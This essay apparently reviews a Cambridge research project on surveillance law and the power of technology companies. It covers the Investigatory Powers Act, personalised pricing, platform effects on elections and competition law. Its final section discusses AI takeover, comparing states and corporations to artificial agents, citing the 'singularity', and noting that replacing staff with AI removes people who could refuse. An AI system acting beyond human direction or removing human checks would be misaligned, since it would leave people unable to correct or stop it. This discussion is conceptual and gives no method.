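David Vincent, one of the visiting fellows, spoke on the proportionality panel with Ní Loideain and the legal scholar Andrew Murray. Vincent's *Privacy: A Short History* runs from medieval disputes between neighbours to Snowden. He had also written about the scandal of 1844, when Parliament learned that the Home Secretary had been ordering the Post Office to open letters to the Italian exile Giuseppe Mazzini. The project wanted to make historical comparisons of this kind. The Victorians were already arguing about secret ministerial warrants, which the double lock was supposed to restrain, but no company then stored a year of everybody's reading habits in case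 the state asked for them.

### Did the project change the law?

CRASSH lists three contributions to Parliament's work on the bill among Ní Loideain's publications: written evidence to the Joint Committee in December 2015, the report of an ad hoc working group, and written evidence on the revised bill in April 2016. Naughton and the Oxford philosopher Tom Simpson had earlier submitted evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee in a personal capacity. They asked for government agencies to meet a higher standard of evidence before getting access to data.

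Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, led the working group, a team of academics and practitioners who divided up the 299-page draft and traced its clauses to their sources. Ní Loideain was one of the 12 people who worked with her. *Some things old, some things new* (2015), published by the Information Law and Policy Centre, sorts the clauses into existing law, amended law and new law. The sorting was useful because the government was presenting internet connection records as the only new power. The team noticed, for instance, that the draft set a standard length of six months for warrants, which would extend some that lasted only three.

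Woods then sent a revised version to the Joint Committee, which used it as the basis for its five-page table of the bill's powers and credited the group. The Information Law and Policy Centre (2016) also reported this use of the evidence. The table helped members of Parliament understand a difficult bill, but it contained no recommendation, and Ní Loideain's share in it was small.

The project's own evidence is harder to trace because none of the 148 written submissions the committee published is under the project's name. One, from Naughton and Vincent, is probably the submission that CRASSH lists, but its publication shows only that the committee received it.

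The committee disagreed with Ní Loideain on the central question. It said that any fixed period risked being arbitrary but that the police had made the case for 12 months "on balance". It also endorsed the double lock. However, it rejected the comparison with an itemised phone bill and asked the government to explain how its scheme differed from one that Denmark had used, which partly addressed her complaint about foreign evidence. The committee may not have been responding to her on these points, since many witnesses had attacked the phone bill comparison and a Danish campaigner had testified in person. Hansard's *Investigatory Powers Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2016) records that Chris Farrimond of the National Crime Agency was still comparing the records to itemised billing in March, after the committee's rejection.

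The government introduced a revised bill on 1 March 2016. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016), its reply to the committees, listed the changes and the recommendations behind them. Judges would review urgent warrants within three working days instead of five, though the Joint Committee had wanted this done within 24 hours. The commissioner could tell people directly if a public body had made a serious error that affected them.

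One change in the revised bill allowed anyone, including a company under a secret order, to give information to the commissioner in confidence. This closely resembled a proposal of Ní Loideain's and addressed much of her concern about companies being gagged. But the Home Office attributed the change to the Joint Committee and the Intelligence and Security Committee, both of which had heard from many other people. The project may have helped build support for the change, though nothing in the record shows that the project caused it.

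Seven parliamentary committees examined the bill before it became law on 29 November 2016. The Act kept 12-month retention. It also required judicial commissioners to approve retention and technical capability notices, a step the Joint Committee had thought unnecessary. It barred the police from using internet connection records to investigate minor crimes, a limit the Labour opposition had pressed for. Two days after the bill became law, the project held a seminar on it. The CRASSH (2016) announcement included Omand's praise alongside the view of Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, that the powers were "more suited to a dictatorship than a democracy".

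### The law since 2016

The courts did more than Parliament to address Ní Loideain's objections. In December 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Watson* that governments could not require general and indiscriminate retention of communications data to fight crime, and that access should be limited to serious crime and normally need approval from a court or an independent body. In 2018 the High Court in London held that the new Act did not meet these requirements on access, though it did not accept that the Act required indiscriminate retention. The government then had an independent office approve most requests, and removed two permitted purposes that Ní Loideain had singled out in 2015, tax collection and public health. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated Article 8, partly because no independent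 body authorised the warrants. It did not forbid bulk interception, and its reasoning gives some support to the double lock.

Parliament widened some of the powers in April 2024 through an amending Act, which relaxed the rules for bulk datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. The Act also let the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency search internet connection records for unknown people who used particular services at particular times, which is close to the kind of search Ross Anderson had warned about. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (IPA 2016)*, a memorandum on the amending bill, records the responsible minister's view that the bill was compatible with human rights.

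The 2024 Act also lets the government require companies to give notice before they change their services in ways that affect surveillance. Privacy International (2023), a campaign group, had warned that an order to remove "electronic protection" could affect all of a company's users. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after newspapers reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data worldwide. Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. That August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order covering only British users. Ministers would not confirm that either order existed. Ní Loideain's concern about secrecy therefore remains relevant, even though a company may now speak to the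 commissioner.

### Data transfers to America

In October 2015 the project held a workshop on the *Schrems* ruling, which the EU's Court of Justice had issued that month. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States, where Snowden had shown that intelligence agencies could obtain it. The court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement thousands of companies used for such transfers. It held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy. Ní Loideain wrote about the ruling's consequences in a 2016 journal article.

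The problem keeps returning because a deal between the EU and the United States cannot by itself change American surveillance law. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a second arrangement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. A third, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and he then appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework depends heavily on a presidential order, which a later president could revoke.

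### Connected devices and "Pax Technica"

Ní Loideain warned in 2015 that surveillance oversight would soon have to deal with internet-connected cars, houses and children's toys. The project later took up the subject at its final event, the day on Philip Howard's book *Pax Technica*.

CRASSH's *Pax Technica* (2017) sets out Howard's thesis that networks of connected devices would bring a kind of stability to world politics, similar to the uneasy stand-off of the Cold War, through a pact between governments and large technology firms. But governments might become less able to control the devices, while companies and criminals gained power. Howard saw great opportunities for society and serious risks to security and privacy. He thought the spread of these devices looked unstoppable but hoped people could learn from the earlier history of the internet.

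CRASSH said the book raised almost as many questions as it answered, and asked the three panels to discuss geopolitics, security and privacy. The hardest question is whether Howard's thesis is consistent, because a pact between states and firms can keep order only if they control the network, yet he also expected states to lose control of it and hostile groups to grow stronger. The Cold War comparison has a similar problem. Nuclear deterrence worked between a few governments that could usually identify an attacker, but in October 2016 attackers took major American websites offline using hijacked webcams and home routers, with software that three young men had written.

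The idea of a pact has proved more accurate as a description of surveillance, although the Apple dispute shows that a company may resist the state. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the state can hack connected devices or require companies to help it obtain the devices' data. A household that installs more microphones and cameras therefore increases the data the state can collect, even without new surveillance laws.

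## The power of technology companies and algorithms

In his talk *Corporate Power in a Digital World* on 22 June 2015, Naughton (2015) distinguished the coercive and surveillance power of states from the power of the few companies that had come to dominate the internet. He asked how these companies' power differed from that of other corporations, and whether the laws states use to regulate corporate power were fit for a digital era.

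### What was new about digital power

Naughton gave oral evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2018, after the project had ended. In the transcript, the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications' *The Internet* (2018), he distinguished the internet from the services that run on it. The network's designers gave it no central owner and did not optimise it for any particular use, so anyone who could write the software could launch a service without asking permission. Naughton said that a handful of companies then captured the network, and he thought that perhaps a billion people believed Facebook was the internet.

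Network effects explain much of this capture. A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as others join. Ten people on a messaging app can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. A rival may write better software and still fail, because anyone who switches alone will have nobody to talk to. Search engines have a related advantage. Google constantly improves because it gets so much data from its users, and Naughton accepted that this was a real benefit to users.

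Companies also gain power by controlling infrastructure that others need. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, Facebook's owner, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Facebook had billions of users but reached most of them through phones running Apple's or Google's software.

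Older companies had both advantages. Naughton cited the American legal scholar Tim Wu, who found that the telephone, radio, television and film all began as open, chaotic technologies and came under the control of a few firms. Theodore Vail of the Bell telephone network promised customers a dial tone and a connection to everyone else on the network, so he was already selling a network effect.

The business model is more likely to be new. Google and Facebook charge advertisers rather than users, so they profit from gathering data and holding people's attention. Naughton used the term "surveillance capitalism" and said the two firms extract, refine and sell data as oil companies do with oil. The comparison is a little misleading, because a company can use the same data many times and usually sells advertisers the ability to target people, not the data itself. Commercial broadcasters also gave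 away programmes and sold audiences to advertisers, but they could not track individual viewers.

Naughton complained that politicians ignored the business model, telling the Lords that nobody had mentioned it when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress that April. He was wrong, because Senator Orrin Hatch had asked how Facebook could sustain a free service, and Zuckerberg had replied, "Senator, we run ads."

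### The Power Switch conference

The project returned to Naughton's questions at The Power Switch, a one-day conference at Magdalene College, Cambridge, on 31 March 2017. In its announcement, CRASSH (2017) also asked whether nation-states could regulate global companies, and how far corporate responsibility extended when companies used AI. The four panels covered corporate, media, state and algorithmic power. The speakers were academics and journalists, and the programme listed nobody from Alphabet, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, the five companies it named.

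In his opening remarks, Runciman cited a phrase from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's latest book that paired people's growing power to filter what they see with the power of others to choose it for them. According to *Power Switch*, one attendee's conference report, Runciman thought these were very different kinds of power. Muting an account changes only what one person reads, while a company that ranks posts changes what millions of people read. The two are connected in practice because the company learns from what people mute and click, so a person may feel in control of a feed while supplying the data the company uses to arrange it.

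Runciman added that most of the kinds of power on the programme were not new, except perhaps algorithmic power. It was sensible to look for novelty there, though the categories overlap. For example, Facebook exercises corporate, media and algorithmic power at once when it ranks news articles.

### Ezrachi on personalised prices

Ariel Ezrachi, an Oxford professor of competition law, gave the most concrete example of what might be new. He spoke on the fourth panel, which the project recorded in *The Power Switch* (2017). According to one attendee's notes, he argued that shoppers think they are savvy because they ignore targeted adverts, but find it much harder to escape prices that software has adjusted for them.

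A shopping site can see a visitor's location and device, how they reached the page and how long they have been hesitating. From such data a seller can estimate how likely this visitor is to buy at each possible price, and then choose the price that gives the highest expected profit:

expected profit = (price − cost) × probability of purchase at that price

Ezrachi's examples fit this formula. An expensive laptop or a wealthy neighbourhood suggests that a visitor can pay more, so the price may go up. Someone who searched first is probably comparing sellers and may get a lower price than someone who came straight to the site. The price may also fall for a visitor who leaves without buying. First-time buyers may get a discount, and a bigger one if they are rich, because the seller hopes to profit from their later purchases, which the simple formula leaves out.

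Suppose a hotel room costs £40 to provide, and one visitor would pay up to £100 for it and another up to £80. If the hotel has to set a single price, it makes the most profit at £80, £40 from each visitor. If it can tell the visitors apart, it charges £100 and £80 and makes £20 more, all of it from the first visitor. But personalised pricing can also help buyers. If the first visitor would pay up to £150 instead, the best single price is £150, and the second visitor gets a room only if prices are personalised, for £80.

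Neither visitor can easily discover what has happened, because each sees only one price. Hotels and airlines also change prices with demand, so a shopper who returns to a higher price cannot tell whether the seller is responding to demand or to the shopper's profile. To find out, they would need someone with a different profile to look up the same room at the same moment. Ezrachi compared online shopping to *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero does not know he lives on a television set. He also pointed out that a site can steer people without changing prices, by ranking cheaper options lower.

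He overgeneralized when he said that people pay the list price or less in a shop but the base price or more online. His own examples include online discounts, so the claim is true only if "base price" means the lowest price anyone gets.

Early evidence supported him on ranking more than on prices. A 2018 European Commission study found that 61 per cent of the 160 shopping sites it checked personalised the order of their offers. It found price differences in only 6 per cent of the situations it tested, and the typical difference was below 2 per cent.

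The tools have since become more common. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that firms selling pricing software had at least 250 clients and could use details as fine as a shopper's mouse movements. The commission did not measure how often shops charged people different prices. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was sometimes 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random experiments that used no personal data, and it soon ended them. The test supports Ezrachi's point about detection, because customers had not noticed the experiments until hundreds of people compared screens, but it doesn't confirm that sellers were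 exploiting what they knew about each customer.

The effects on buyers are also more mixed than his talk suggested. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran pricing experiments with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, whose customers are businesses. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19 per cent over the best single price, and that customers as a whole would be worse off, although more than 60 per cent of them would pay less.

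Algorithms can also raise prices without using personal data. In a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. Shoppers could compare these prices and still pay more. New York's 2025 law would not help them, because it makes sellers disclose an algorithm's role only when it has used personal data to set a price.

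The project considered the broader question of what the public gets in return for such data at "Outnumbered!", a workshop on statistics and the public interest on 1 June 2017. In its announcement, CRASSH (2017) described collecting information about the public as an exchange whose terms had become harder to see as the information became more numerical. Speakers used cases from insurance, official statistics and electoral strategy, and Frank Pasquale responded to one of the sessions. A government that runs a census can at least point to the schools and hospitals it plans with the results, whereas the shopper in Ezrachi's example can't tell whether supplying data leads to a discount or a surcharge.

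### Elections and public debate

Naughton's extreme case of the internet changing politics is the Russian hacking of the 2016 American election. The hackers stole emails from Democratic Party officials, but much of the hacking's influence came from ordinary newspapers and television channels reporting the contents.

In November 2015 Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a specialist on the relationship between old and new media and then director of research at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, gave a talk at CRASSH at the project's invitation (CRASSH, 2015). He and Sarah Ganter were studying how news organisations dealt with search engines and social media, and *Platforms and publishers* (Nielsen, 2016) summarised the work in a lecture for a conference in Prague. *Platform Power in Turbulent Times* (2016), a set of notes on that lecture, reports his view that platforms both empower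 and control publishers. They bring readers, but they also organise access to the news and influence what publishers invest in. For example, publishers moved staff and money into video when Facebook promoted it. Facebook was then overstating the average time people spent watching, an error it admitted in September 2016.

*Tech giants and civic power*, a 2016 King's College London study by Martin Moore, who spoke on the conference's media panel, treated such influence on public life as a separate problem from privacy and security. But influence over the news does not automatically give a company influence over votes. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Five pieces you should probably read on the US election*, the political scientist Helen Margetts doubted that echo chambers decide elections, because they reach people who already agree, while campaigns need to reach the undecided. She had earlier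 argued for a different effect, unpredictable bursts of collective action, in a talk in the project's own series, listed in the University of Cambridge's *Social media and political turbulence*.

The largest experiments since then mostly support her caution. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, the users' political attitudes and polarisation had not measurably changed. In a related experiment, about 35,000 people agreed to stop using Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six, and the longer break had little or no effect on turnout or polarisation.

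A more recent experiment by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, did find an effect. It assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched away from it did not move back. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. The Meta researchers might have found so little because the algorithm they switched off had already shaped whom people followed for years. But the algorithm on X did not significantly change which party people identified with.

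None of these experiments can rule out effects on a whole society. If a platform makes politicians angrier or newspapers more sensational, people who leave it will still live with the results. Small effects can also matter in a close race. In 2010 Facebook showed 61 million American users a reminder to vote, and researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. Facebook showed the reminder to supporters of both parties, but a company that showed it only to one side could help that side without persuading anyone, and outsiders would find this as hard to detect as a personalised price. This would be a clear case of Runciman's power to choose what others see, although there is no good evidence that a company has done this.

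Belief in the power of platforms can itself disrupt an election. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The reports suggested that the campaign had broken the rules, but nobody showed how many votes it had changed.

### Naughton and the law

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) lists Naughton's written evidence but cites other witnesses in its passage on data monopolies. It warns that the growing power of a few companies could damage British AI start-ups, and asks the government and the competition regulator to review how those companies use data. One witness, the Center for Data Innovation, argued that data monopolies do not exist because people who give their data to one company can also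 give it to another. That is true of an address or date of birth, but no individual can give a new search engine the billions of queries that Google has learned from.

In his oral evidence to the other Lords committee that year, Naughton explained why competition law struggled with free services. Regulators had traditionally looked for a dominant firm that overcharged its customers, but Google's users paid nothing and liked the product, so punishing the company could look like punishing excellence. He added that Google's real customers were the advertisers, who might have a better case.

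The American courts later took a similar approach. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. He also found that Google could raise the price of text adverts without fear of losing business. The ruling showed that a law of 1890 could apply to a free digital service. But the case was slow, as the government had sued in 2020, and the remedy was fairly mild. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Two months later another judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta, finding that it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

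Naughton offered the Lords the "provocative proposition" that only authoritarian regimes would be able to control these companies. That already looks too strong, as democracies have since tried harder than he expected. The EU's Digital Markets Act and a British Act of 2024 let regulators impose rules on the largest firms in advance, without first proving an abuse in court. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the EU law. The fines are small for such companies, and it is too early to say whether the rules have made the markets more open.

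He also told the committee that he would happily pay for Facebook to avoid giving it his data. Meta began offering British users a paid version without adverts in 2025. This gives people a choice about advertising but does not reduce network effects, since subscribers still have to use the service their friends use.

Naughton was stricter about algorithms. He was happy for Google Maps to choose a route across London but saw no justification for letting a machine decide on a loan, a school place or parole. He said no algorithm should affect a person's life chances without human oversight or a body that could be held responsible. He warned that ministers and executives were "dazzled" by machine learning, citing Google's flu tracker, which predicted outbreaks from search queries but failed when a different kind of flu appeared. His remedy of human oversight has a related problem, because a dazzled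 official may simply approve whatever the machine recommends. British law has moved away from his position. A 2025 Act allowed more decisions to be made without human involvement, although people can still contest a significant decision and ask for a human to intervene.

### Runciman on artificial agents

In *How Democracy Ends* (2018), Runciman saw a good case for calling Zuckerberg a bigger threat to American democracy than Donald Trump, though he did not think Zuckerberg meant to harm it. In *Power in the Digital Age*, a podcast made from the Power Switch conference, Runciman and Carr (2017) had asked where Zuckerberg ended and Facebook began. The question is fair because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, and neither investors nor the public can remove him.

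Later events count against the ranking. Trump tried to overturn the result of the 2020 election. Facebook suspended his account after his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021, an unusual exercise of private power over a sitting president. But a company that can decide whom its users hear from still has reason to fear the government. In January 2025, with Trump back in office, Meta paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

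Runciman took a longer view in his later book *The Handover* (2023), which was not a project publication. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Handing Over Control with David Runciman* summarises the book's thesis. People in Silicon Valley talk of a "singularity", when machines able to decide and act for themselves will take over. Runciman argues that something similar happened a few hundred years ago, when people began building states and corporations. These artificial agents, with abilities far beyond those of any individual, have made people richer, safer and healthier, but may yet destroy them.

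The argument depends on treating an institution as an agent in its own right. Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. A state can owe a debt or be bound by a treaty after everyone who agreed to it has died, so its commitments can't simply be those of particular people. Modern citizens depend on such agents and cannot easily switch them off. If Runciman is right, AI is arriving in a world that artificial agents already run, and much depends on which of them control AI.

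The institute's summary exaggerates in saying that "no one" points out this precedent. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross called corporations slow AIs, and Ted Chiang compared technology companies to the runaway machines their founders feared. The summary also says that states and corporations "need never die". Most companies do die, often within a few decades, and competition and bankruptcy are among the main ways societies control them.

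Robert Miles, a British AI safety educator, had raised a deeper objection to this kind of comparison in a 2018 video. A corporation can do far more work than a person, but its ideas come from its employees, so it cannot think of anything no human could, or think much faster than they do. An AI system might do both, in which case experience with corporations would be a poor guide. Runciman's claim about control, however, requires only that institutions act in ways no individual can direct or stop, even if they are no cleverer than people.

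Another difference, more important for democracy, is that states and corporations have always needed people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse, strike or leak. Hobbes's artificial man was made of human beings, who gave it power and could also withhold it. Edward Snowden could expose mass surveillance because the American government had to employ people like him to run it. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI has fewer people who can disobey it.
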